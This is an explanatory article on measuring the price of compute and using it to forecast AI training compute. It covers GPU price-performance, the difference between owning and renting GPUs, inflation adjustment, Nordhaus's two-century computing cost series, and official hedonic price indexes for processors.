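# The price of compute over time and its use in forecasting AI training

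## What a price of compute measures

The price of compute is what it costs to have a computer carry out a given amount of arithmetic. Researchers usually quote the inverse, the number of operations one dollar buys, which rises as the price falls. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care about this price because training an AI model, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal values (its parameters) while it processes data, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The total for one model is its training compute.

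Developers have to buy that arithmetic, which gives a simple identity:

training compute = money spent × operations per dollar

The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. A forecaster who expects a company to spend $1 billion on a run in 2030 therefore also needs an estimate of operations per dollar in 2030 to predict the run's size. The yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. If spending tripled every year and operations per dollar grew by 50%, training compute would grow by a factor of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 each year.

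The identity is true by definition, but only if the spending and the price are for the same thing. Spending on chips must be paired with the price of chips, and spending on rented machines with the rental price. Mixing the two can make a forecast wrong by a factor of three or more, as an example below shows.

### Operations, speeds and number formats

The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as a set of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. The "TFLOPS" on a vendor's specification sheet is also a speed, trillions of operations per second, though it can be misread as a number of operations.

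A chip's price-performance is its speed divided by its purchase price, in FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives the price-performance of graphics processing units (GPUs) over time, based on their launch prices. GPUs do many calculations at once, and most AI developers use them for training. Calculating how much work a dollar buys also requires knowing how long the chip will run.

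A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits gives less precision but more operations per second. The table shows this for the H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022. The speeds come from NVIDIA's data sheet. The price of $26,000 is an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of what buyers paid for the chip in 2025.

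| Number format | Bits per number | Peak speed, FLOP/s | FLOP/s per dollar | Bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| FP16 | 16 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| FP8 | 8 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

One chip at one price thus has three price-performance figures, and the FP16 figure is about fifteen times the FP32 figure. Halving the bits accounts for only part of that difference. The H100 also does its 16-bit and 8-bit work on Tensor Cores, circuits NVIDIA designed for multiplying matrices (the main operation in AI models), while the FP32 figure is for its general-purpose units.

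Our World in Data uses FP32 so that old and new chips are comparable, although this leaves out the faster formats on newer GPUs. Epoch AI multiplies peak speed by the number of bits in the format, which gives bit-operations per second, the last column of the table. On that measure, a chip that does twice as many operations at half the width scores the same. Both choices are reasonable, but a growth rate from one series does not apply to the other, because part of the historical gain in AI chips came from the move to shorter formats and specialised circuits.

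For the worked example below, 16-bit speed is a reasonable middle choice. The H100 can also train partly in FP8, using software that switches between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation layer by layer (NVIDIA, 2022).

NVIDIA's data sheet lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOPS, twice the figure in the table. According to a footnote, that speed applies "with sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip part of the work when enough of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern. The speed for ordinary, dense calculations is half as high, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Using the higher number for dense calculations would overstate the operations per dollar by a factor of two.

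### Peak speed and achieved speed

Even the dense figure is a theoretical maximum. The share of it that a real workload achieves is called utilisation. Epoch AI lists several factors that reduce utilisation, including software, model structure, the network between chips and memory speed.

The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes from its memory and perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations each second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program must therefore do nearly 300 operations for every byte it reads, or about 600 for every 16-bit number. Large matrix multiplications can reuse each number that often, but in many other training steps the arithmetic units have to wait for data. They also wait while chips exchange results, which happens constantly in a training run on thousands of GPUs.

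### Four prices that people confuse

The **purchase price** is what a buyer pays for the chip. Price-performance series use this price, which excludes the server around the chip and the electricity it uses. The price also depends on the buyer. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own use and pay their manufacturing partners for them, so Epoch AI records those chips at roughly their procurement cost, while NVIDIA's customers pay a price that includes NVIDIA's margin.

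The **owner's full cost** is the chip's purchase price spread over the hours it will work, plus everything else the owner pays for: the rest of the server, networking, the building, power, cooling, staff and borrowing. Few owners publish it, so analysts usually have to model it.

The **hourly rent** is what a customer pays to use someone else's GPU for an hour, in dollars per GPU-hour. Rents vary with the seller and the contract length. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, tracks terms from on-demand use up to five years, according to its post *The Great GPU Shortage*. A rental index averages rents for one chip model. For example, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean of rents from large cloud companies, smaller specialist clouds and online marketplaces.

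The **price of a model's output** is what AI companies charge their users, normally per million tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. This is not a price of compute, although people often cite its fall as evidence that compute is getting cheaper. It also depends on how many operations the model uses per token, which varies with the model's size and design, and it includes the seller's margin.

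*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how far token prices can diverge from hardware prices. It estimates how fast the cost of running models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell for a given score between April 2024 and late 2025. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms all contributed to that fall. To isolate the algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition between hosts should keep the margins on those models thin. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attribute the remaining factor of about 3 a year to algorithms. The estimate is rough, since it assumes that margins on open models stayed about constant. It still shows that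 a forecaster who put the factor of 5 to 10 into the identity would be counting better algorithms as cheaper arithmetic, and would count them twice if the forecast had a separate term for algorithmic progress.

NVIDIA's H100 product page provides a smaller example of the same point. It cites SemiAnalysis tests from April 2026 in which the cost of running one open-weight model fell 4.5-fold, from about $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 to $0.02 on a B200, a chip of the next generation. Epoch AI puts the peak performance per dollar of the GB200, a close relative of the B200, at only 1.76 times that of the H100. The two figures can differ this much because the B200 test also used different serving software, and because serving a model depends heavily on memory, which peak arithmetic speed leaves out.

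The price also depends on the seller. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones and finds that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for roughly a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, even though both might run on the same kind of GPU at the same rent.

### From dollars to operations

To convert a purchase price or a rent into operations per dollar, one divides the work that the chip does in an hour by what the hour costs:

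FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ cost per hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For a renter the cost per hour is simply the rent. For an owner it is:

cost per hour = purchase price ÷ hours of life + running costs per hour

An H100 at 40% utilisation does 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. If the owner paid $26,000 and runs the chip around the clock for four years (35,040 hours), it costs $0.74 an hour before running costs, and a dollar buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the mid-October level of an index of actual rental transactions as $2.74 an hour. A customer who rents the same chip at that price gets about 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so the owner gets about 3.7 times as much compute per dollar as the renter.

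Only the speed in this calculation is a published specification. The $26,000 is an estimate, and the 40% utilisation and the four years are assumptions. Utilisation affects both results in the same proportion. The owner gets 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at 30% and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ at 50%. Utilisation also has to include idle time, so chips that achieve 40% while running but stand idle for a quarter of the hours have an overall utilisation of 30%.

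How long a GPU lasts affects the price of compute only for its owner. Many accounts assume six years, which Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* treats as a GPU's normal useful life. Over six years, the H100 would cost $0.49 an hour and yield 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

Electricity explains very little of the gap between owning and renting. The H100 draws at most 700 watts, so at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs seven cents an hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled that, it would be small next to a $2.00 difference. The server, the network, the building, the staff and the interest on borrowed money cost more, and the chip-only figure omits all of them. A company that rents out GPUs must also recover the cost of the hours when nobody rents them.

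These costs probably don't explain the whole gap. A difference of $2.00 an hour comes to $70,000 per chip over four years, nearly three times the price of the chip. Some of that is probably profit, and some is probably due to scarcity. Asianet Newsable reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found 2026 rents for every GPU model it tracked to be 9% to 143% higher than if they had fallen in a straight line over a six-year life. H100 rents rose 35% during that year, although the chip was no faster. Rents change with current demand for GPUs, whereas a purchase price spread over four years stays fixed until the owner has to buy again.

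The apparent cost of a training run depends heavily on which price is used. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Buying the chips costs $260 million. The run takes up only 90 days of their four-year life, so its share of the purchase price is about $16 million. Renting the same chips for 90 days at $2.74 an hour each costs about $59 million. All three sums appear in discussions of training costs, and each needs its own figure for operations per dollar. Multiplying the $260 million by the owner's 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar would overstate the run's compute by a factor of sixteen, because the calculation assumes that the chips spend all four years on the run.

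### Constant dollars and doubling times

Comparisons of prices over time can use current or constant dollars. Current dollars are the amounts people actually paid. Constant dollars restate those amounts at the price level of one chosen year, using a general price index, or deflator.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The chip's speed stayed the same, so its performance per dollar rose by 15% in current dollars. In constant 2025 dollars, it rose by 25% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. The second figure is higher because of inflation. A dollar bought more in early 2023 than in late 2025, so the original $30,000 price is equivalent to a larger sum in 2025 dollars.

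Both Epoch AI and Our World in Data use the US consumer price index to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data acknowledges that the choice is not obvious, since no comprehensive price index for AI goods exists, but uses consumer prices because they show what else the money could have bought. For forecasting, the choice of index matters less than measuring spending and price-performance in the same dollars, either current or constant. Company accounts report spending in current dollars. A forecaster who multiplies the growth of that spending by the growth of price-performance in constant dollars will overestimate the growth of computation by about 3% a year at recent inflation rates, or roughly 30% over a decade.

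Growth rates themselves come in two forms. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time in years is:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips that buyers purchased from 2023 to 2025 grew by 49% a year in constant dollars. The doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.399, or 1.7 years. In current dollars the growth was 45% a year, which gives 1.9 years. To go the other way, one raises 2 to the power of one over the doubling time: a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(1/2) = 1.41, or 41% a year.

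If a dollar buys 49% more operations than it did a year earlier, the price of an operation has fallen by 33%, not 49%, because each operation costs 1 ÷ 1.49 = 0.67 of what it did.

When growth factors multiply, the reciprocals of their doubling times add. If spending doubled every year and performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, training compute would double 1 + 1/1.7 ≈ 1.6 times a year, or about once every seven and a half months.

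## The long series from hand calculation to early microprocessors

A price series that starts before the 1940s needs a unit other than the floating-point operation, because clerks and adding machines did not use floating-point arithmetic. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), presents a series covering 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus had to estimate each device's speed and cost in a way that works for a clerk as well as for a computer.

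### A unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus defines one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He based this on a 1909 booklet from the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec and his own tests. In the booklet, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, which is about six times as fast.

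The speed of these early devices depended heavily on the user. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. From this, Nordhaus estimates that the champion had about four and a half times the power of hand calculation. Japanese licensing exams from the 1950s suggest that a user at the lowest grade was only about 10% faster than someone working by hand.

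Until the Second World War almost all commercial machines could only add, so addition time is a fair measure of their speed. Where a machine could not multiply, Nordhaus assumes that its user multiplied by repeated addition. Computers also differ in memory and in word length, which is the number of bits a machine handles at once. To put them on the same scale as the calculators, he uses a formula from Moravec:

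computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The denominator is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator estimates how much information each operation handles, so if two machines are equally fast, the one with longer words or more memory scores higher.

For computers from the 1940s to about 1975, Nordhaus uses a similar formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Knight added the time a machine spends on input and output and fitted his formula to computers' performance on real programs. For later machines, Nordhaus uses benchmarks, which are timed tests on a fixed set of programs. The SPEC2000 benchmark, for example, includes playing chess, compiling software and simulating a crash.

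The VAX 11-780, a computer from 1978, connects the modern benchmarks to the older measures. By convention, its speed is one MIPS, or one million instructions per second. Dividing another computer's benchmark score by the VAX's score gives that computer's speed in MIPS. Nordhaus puts the VAX at about 150 million times the power of hand calculation, so any computer's MIPS rating also gives its power relative to hand calculation.

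Small errors at each link in such a chain could add up to a large one. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time simple arithmetic on a Dell computer with a 1.7 GHz processor. It did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. When he put these times directly into Moravec's formula, he found the Dell to be 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion.

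The check is less informative about the starting point of the series. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier version of the paper, put a Dell with the same clock speed at only 75 billion times hand calculation. The estimated gap between hand calculation and a personal computer grew more than fivefold in the later version.

The index also rises faster than arithmetic speed alone. Based on the test times, with seven additions counted for each multiplication, the Dell was about 46 billion times as fast as a clerk. Its index score is roughly nine times that, partly because scores under Moravec's formula also increase with memory and word length. Joining the index to a series in FLOP/s therefore requires a conversion factor. Nordhaus uses 475 of his units per FLOP/s and calls this rough. The factor in the 2002 version, restated in the 2007 units, is about 375.

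### From a machine's price to the cost of a computation

Nordhaus turns a purchase price into an owner's cost per hour, as in the H100 example, but he also counts interest. He assumes that the owner gives up 10% of the price each year in interest, after inflation, and loses another 10% as the machine depreciates. He also assumes that the machine runs for 2,000 hours a year, about the working year of an office:

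capital cost per hour = purchase price × (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2,000

He then adds operating costs, which for hand calculation are simply wages, and divides by the machine's computer power.

The appendix to Nordhaus's 2002 paper lists prices and costs for each machine. The table below converts five of its entries into costs per hour, in 1996 dollars. The unit in the 2002 version is about one millionth of a VAX, so the last column is roughly the cost of using a one-MIPS machine for one second.

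| Device | Purchase price | Capital cost per hour | Operating cost per hour | Cost of a million units for one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation, 1890 | $1 | under $0.01 | $2.17 | $16,400 |
| Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | $5,630 | $0.56 | $2.66 | $3,620 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | $3.3 million | $330 | $15 | $65 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | $5,610 | $0.56 | $0.15 | $0.00099 |
| Dell Dimension 4300S, 2002 | $998 | $0.10 | $0.17 | $0.000000027 |

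The clerk's time made up more than four-fifths of the cost of using a Burroughs calculator. A better calculator could save some of that time, but someone still had to press the keys. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, cost almost 600 times as much as the Burroughs machine, but it could do 5,000 additions a second, while a clerk with the Burroughs did about one every three seconds. ENIAC's cost per computation was 55 times lower.

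The 15 cents an hour for the IBM PC is too little to include anyone's wage, so part of the fall in cost between 1905 and 1981 comes from counting the operator's time for the earlier machine but not the user's time for the later one. This matters little for the overall trend. Leaving out the clerk would reduce the Burroughs figure from $3,620 to $634, a factor of about six, while the cost fell by a factor of more than three million between the two machines.

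Other assumptions affect the level of the series more than its growth. The assumed depreciation rate was 30% in a 2001 draft, 20% in the text of the 2002 version and 10% in 2007. The 10% rate looks low, given that each year's new machines offered far more power for the same money. But a higher rate would raise the capital cost of all machines by the same proportion, so the growth rate would hardly change wherever capital is most of the cost. The hours of use matter when comparing the series with modern figures. The H100 in the earlier example ran all 8,760 hours of the year. At 2,000 hours a year, its capital cost per operation would be more than four times as high.

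The trend line also depends on how many machines of each type the sample contains, because the cost of a computation could differ widely between them. In 1985, according to the same appendix, a computation on a Digital VAX 785 cost 33 times as much as one on an IBM PC/AT. Nordhaus notes that the differences were much smaller among the computers of the 1990s.

### Growth by period

To measure growth in different periods, Nordhaus fits a line with bends in it to the logarithm of cost, using 235 of the devices:

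ln(cost) = *a* + *b*₀ × year + *b*₁ × (years since 1945) + *b*₂ × (years since 1955) + …

Each "years since" term is zero until its date and then rises by one a year. A new term starts every ten years up to 1995. The slope in any period is the sum of the coefficients that apply by then. Before 1945 the slope is -0.006. The coefficient for 1945 is -0.445, so the slope from 1945 to 1955 is -0.451.

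These slopes are continuous rates, which differ from ordinary yearly growth when growth is fast. A slope of -0.451 means that computations per dollar grow by 57% a year, since *e*^0.451 = 1.57. The table gives Nordhaus's slopes, in constant dollars, with the equivalent yearly growth and doubling time.

| Period | Slope of ln(cost) per year | Growth in computations per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
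| Before 1945 | -0.006 | 0.6% a year | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | -0.451 | 57% a year | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | -0.425 | 53% a year | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | -0.363 | 44% a year | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | -0.216 | 24% a year | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | -0.743 | 110% a year | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | -0.608 | 84% a year | 1.1 years |

Only the changes in trend at 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than the statistical error. The growth rates for single decades between them are less certain, and the slowest period differs between versions of the study. In the 2001 draft, the slowest decade after the war was the 1960s. In the 2002 version, growth was about equally slow in the 1960s and the 1970s, at 30% and 29% a year. In the 2007 version, the slowest period was 1975 to 1985. Nordhaus writes that he could not determine when the slowdown happened or what caused it.

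The evidence for a break in the trend around the Second World War is much stronger. A test for the most likely date gives 1944, although the break could have come in the years on either side. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the computing capability of a skilled clerk. Then engineers replaced mechanical parts with relays and vacuum tubes and learned to store programs in the machine's memory.

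The break also appears in the speed of addition, so it is not due only to Nordhaus's switch from addition time to Knight's formula at about the same date. From 1900 to 1978, addition speed grew at nearly the same rate as his index, and ENIAC could add more than 10,000 times as fast as the Burroughs machine.

The rapid fall in the cost of computing began two decades before Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors in a given area of a chip was doubling every year. By then, computations per dollar had been growing by more than 50% a year since World War II, first on vacuum tubes and then on individual transistors.

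Nordhaus's main table shows that from 1850 to 2006, speed rose by a factor of 2 trillion, computations per constant dollar by 7.1 trillion and computations per hour's wage by 73 trillion. His abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 to 76 trillion. The wage measure rose most because an hour's pay bought about ten times as many goods in 2006 as in 1850. Computations per constant dollar is the relevant measure for forecasting training compute. Nearly all of its growth came from 1945 onwards, when the rates multiply to a factor of almost 3 trillion.

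### What the index leaves out

Nordhaus measures the cost of running standard computations. His index excludes both the cost and the contribution of software, programming languages, input and output equipment and network connections, which account for much of a computer's usefulness and improved enormously over the period. He notes that for an adding machine, the main item excluded is a roll of paper.

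The tasks also changed. An ideal index would follow the price of every computing task, from adding up ledgers to predicting the weather, and weight each by its importance. Nobody recorded how much computing went to each task, so Nordhaus had to move from one set of tests to the next without such weights.

He argues that this probably makes the index understate progress. For addition alone, the price fell about as fast as the index. Many modern tasks were impossible a century ago at any realistic cost, so an index based on today's tasks would have fallen faster. This bias matters less for forecasts of training compute, which depend on the price of arithmetic rather than the usefulness of computers.

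Benchmarks can also disagree about the same machines. Nordhaus and an assistant, Eric Weese, compared two benchmarks on 30 personal computers tested between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar grew at a continuous rate of 38% a year on one and 24% on the other. They asked the publishers about the difference and got no explanation. Over the decade to 2002, a set of office-style tests showed growth of 52% a year and Nordhaus's own index showed 62%, a difference that compounds to a factor of 2.7.

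The index uses the price of the whole computer. In late 2005, a Dell that cost $809 contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered items such as the hard drive, ports, assembly and software. In an illustrative calculation, Nordhaus assumes that computation accounted for all of a computer's cost in 1965 but only a quarter in 2005. Pricing only the computation would then raise the average fall in cost from 45% to 48% a year. The effect on the level would be much larger, and continuing the series with processor prices would produce an apparent fourfold drop in cost at the switch.

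The figures from before 1945 are the least reliable. Nordhaus and Weese collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and consider the speed and price reasonably reliable for 12 of them. For some early machines, the reported speeds differ between sources by a factor of three.

Nordhaus's prices fall considerably faster than those in official US statistics, and the economists Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton have since extended his series.

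### Four long-run series compared

Other researchers have built long series of their own. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four of them. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI, and it wanted to know how quickly the computing power that a dollar buys had grown. Besides a 2001 version of Nordhaus's paper, it looked at three sources:

- Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008), which plots processors by price and speed;
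- a series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), who extended earlier data to that year;
- a Wikipedia list of what it cost at different dates to assemble hardware capable of a billion FLOP/s, or one gigaFLOPS.

The table shows what each one measured and how many years computing power per dollar took to grow tenfold.

| Series | Measure of speed | Main source of data | Years per tenfold gain, long run | Years per tenfold gain, recent |
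|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Standardised operations | Moravec | about 5, since 1940 | about 4, 1980–2001 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | John McCallum's list | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | John McCallum's list | 7.7 | no estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | largely Moravec | about 5, since 1940 | about 4, 2000–2014 |
| Wikipedia | FLOP/s | various, often without citations | 3.9, since 1961 | 3.2, 1997–2015 |

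AI Impacts concludes from these figures that computing power per dollar probably grew tenfold about every four years in the 25 years before 2015. That is 78% a year, or a doubling every 1.2 years. Its own data on the cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2017 suggest much slower growth, tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

The long-run figures differ more and depend on the unit. MIPS counts instructions of any kind. Nordhaus compares it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute, because an instruction may handle a short word or a long one and may do a simple addition or a slow division. Sandberg and Bostrom's second series uses FLOP/s on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves large systems of linear equations. This series is closer to what an AI forecaster needs, and it grows more slowly, at 35% a year rather than 51%. Over sixty years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of about 800.

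The Wikipedia list also uses FLOP/s but gives a tenfold gain every 3.9 years, twice as fast as Sandberg and Bostrom's. AI Impacts prefers the slower figure because the Wikipedia list has only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom have hundreds. The list has few entries even up to 1997. For dates when no single machine could reach a billion FLOP/s, it gives the total price of the fast machines that would in theory have been needed to reach that speed.

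The list's 2015 entry may also be wrong. AI Impacts spent about half an hour trying to confirm it and failed, and the listed price was less than a tenth of the lowest price it found elsewhere. If the listed price is ten times too low, the time for a tenfold gain since 1997 rises from 3.2 to 3.8 years, which is close to the other series.

AI Impacts also suspects a mistake in the main graph of Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001). Its vertical axis, in dollars per million standardised operations per second, differs from other sources such as Moravec by about seven orders of magnitude. Different units may explain the gap. Moravec's data give the price of buying a machine, whereas the July 2001 draft of Nordhaus's paper gives the cost of using one for a second. With the draft's 10% interest, 30% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, one second costs about one eighteen-millionth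 of the purchase price, a difference of a little over seven orders of magnitude.

AI Impacts examined a different version of Nordhaus's paper from the same year, so this explanation holds only if he calculated costs the same way in that version. If he did, the growth rates are unaffected, but a reader who reads the axis as purchase prices will be wrong by a factor of many millions. In the terms used for modern chips, Nordhaus's costs correspond to FLOP per dollar, and Moravec's data to price-performance.

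### Why their agreement is weak evidence

The two series that show a tenfold gain about every five years since 1940 both draw on Moravec's data. His books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998) list machines with their cost, memory, word length and speed. Nordhaus drew heavily on this work for the 2001 draft. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who took most of their data from Moravec.

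If Moravec overestimated the speed of a 1940s machine, both series would contain the same error and would still agree just as closely. Their agreement mainly shows that two groups of researchers processed the same list in similar ways.

The list contained errors. When Nordhaus tried to trace the figures for 18 machines from before 1943, he found at least partial data for ten. He asked the people who had compiled the figures how they had arrived at them and got no useful answer. In the 2002 version, he reports that some of Moravec's data were inaccurate and that he and Weese set out to check all of them against original sources. They also added 80 machines and changed the way they measured speed. The estimate of average growth since 1940 fell from 55% a year in the draft to just under 50%. The closeness of these two estimates is better evidence for the long-run rate than the match with Muehlhauser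 and Rieber, because the revisions could have contradicted the earlier result.

Sandberg and Bostrom's series is more independent. It uses a list of processor prices and speeds that John McCallum compiled, and AI Impacts found no sign that this list draws directly on Moravec's. Its rate for MIPS, a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, therefore usefully supports a figure of about five years. The series is less independent of Nordhaus's later work, since he used McCallum's data for recent computers in both 2002 and 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated their margin of error, 5.3 to 5.9 years, by repeatedly resampling their list. It measures how much the result depends on which machines are in the sample, but does not account for errors that affect the whole list.

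A shared error matters less over a longer period. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series rises by 14.2 orders of magnitude over 74 years. If its starting point were wrong by a factor of ten, the time for a tenfold gain would be at most 5.6 years instead of 5.2. In the 48 years before the 1940s, the same series rises by only 2.4 orders of magnitude, so an error of that size could change the time for a tenfold gain from 20 years to anywhere between 14 and 34. The 2001 version of Nordhaus's paper that AI Impacts used shows computing power per dollar falling in that early period, although both series rely on Moravec's list.

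## Official price indexes and processor prices to 2022

Nordhaus's series stops in 2006, but government statistical agencies regularly publish price indexes for computers and chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the producer price index (PPI), which tracks the prices producers charge for goods, including processors. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has a price index for computers in the national accounts. Both agencies try to measure how much prices would have changed if the products had stayed the same. Computers improve so quickly that the result depends heavily on how the agency separates price changes from improvements in quality.

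### Matching and hedonic regression

The simplest method is a matched-model index, which follows the same products over time. A statistician records the prices of a set of chips in two periods and averages the price changes for those on sale in both. The index compares each chip only with itself, so differences in quality between chips do not affect it.

A matched-model index works well when sellers cut the prices of old products as better ones arrive, but otherwise it can fail to capture the improvement at all. Suppose a company sells a chip with a speed of 100 for $200. A year later it launches a chip with a speed of 140, also for $200, and keeps the old chip's price the same. The price per unit of speed has fallen 29%, from $2.00 to $1.43, but the index doesn't change because the only chip on sale in both years still costs $200. If the company had cut the old chip's price to $143 to keep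 it competitive, the index would have fallen by 29%.

*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) compares two Intel processors that launched at the same price. The i5-6400 came out in 2015 at $182, and the i5-7400 replaced it in 2017. The newer chip had a base clock speed of 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7 GHz, with the same number of cores (separate processing units), amount of fast memory and power rating.

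Hedonic regression uses prices of different products to estimate what buyers pay for quality. A simple version is:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(speed) + *d* × (second period) + error

The "second period" term is 1 for prices from the later period and 0 for prices from the earlier one. The coefficient *b* measures how price rises with speed, and *d* measures how the price of a given speed changed between the periods. Suppose the company in the example also sells a chip twice as fast for twice the price each year, and the new chips replace the old ones. Then *b* is 1 and *d* is -0.336. Since *e*^-0.336 = 0.71, the regression gives the correct fall of 29%. If the old chips stayed on sale at their old prices, including them would make the estimated fall smaller.

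An agency can also use a regression to value one improved component. In an example from *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, a BLS overview, a computer gains 32 megabytes of memory at an unchanged price. Using the regression's estimate of $1.686 per megabyte, the agency counts the extra memory as a quality improvement worth $53.95.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics used regressions for personal computers in the consumer price index from 1998 to 2003, then switched to component values it found on the internet, according to its *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment*. The agency considered the regressions' adjustments for chip speed unreliable and never applied them.

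### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus objects that official hedonic indexes price the parts of a computer rather than what it can do. A BLS regression for desktop computers, which the agency dropped after 2003, included clock speed, memory, hard-drive size and whether the machine came with speakers, but no benchmark score. Such an index measures the price of computing accurately only if the price of each component reflects how much it adds to the computer's power.

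The table compares official indexes with Nordhaus's own. He reports logarithmic rates, converted here into ordinary yearly falls after general inflation.

| Index | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 17% |
| BEA, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 25% |
| PPI, personal workstations and computers | 1993–2004 | 27% |
| PPI, semiconductors and related devices | 1990–2004 | 40% |
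| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | 40% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 44% |

In his text, Nordhaus reports that the BEA's computer index fell somewhat faster from 1969 to 2004, by about 21% a year. With either figure, the gap between that index and his own compounds to a factor of more than 10,000 over 35 years.

He thinks the more important reason for the gap is that the parts of a computer that do no computing have fallen in price more slowly. The BEA needs an index for whole computers to adjust spending on them for inflation. The chip index is a better match for the price of arithmetic alone, and until 2004 it fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's.

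### Intel's list prices after 2004

The chip index then fell much more slowly, although processors kept improving. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) traces much of the slowdown to Intel's list prices. Intel cut prices within a year of launch for every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those from 2004 to 2009, and only about 20% of those from 2010 to 2012. List prices had begun to behave as in the invented example, and the PPI for microprocessors was a matched-model index.

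Intel may have kept its prices constant, or it may have given large customers growing discounts that did not appear on its price lists. Nobody outside the company has the data to tell which. In either case, the list prices of older chips are a poor guide to what most buyers paid. Byrne and colleagues therefore prefer a regression that uses only the first four quarterly prices of each chip and measures quality with SPEC scores, the family of benchmarks Nordhaus used for recent computers. They could match 177 Intel desktop chips to a score. The table shows their estimates of the yearly fall in price, in current dollars.

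| Method | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, early prices only | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices only | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| PPI for microprocessors | 48% | 26% | 6% |

From 2009 to 2013, the preferred index fell by a total of 89% and the PPI by 22%. All the methods agree closely for the years up to 2004, when Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips.

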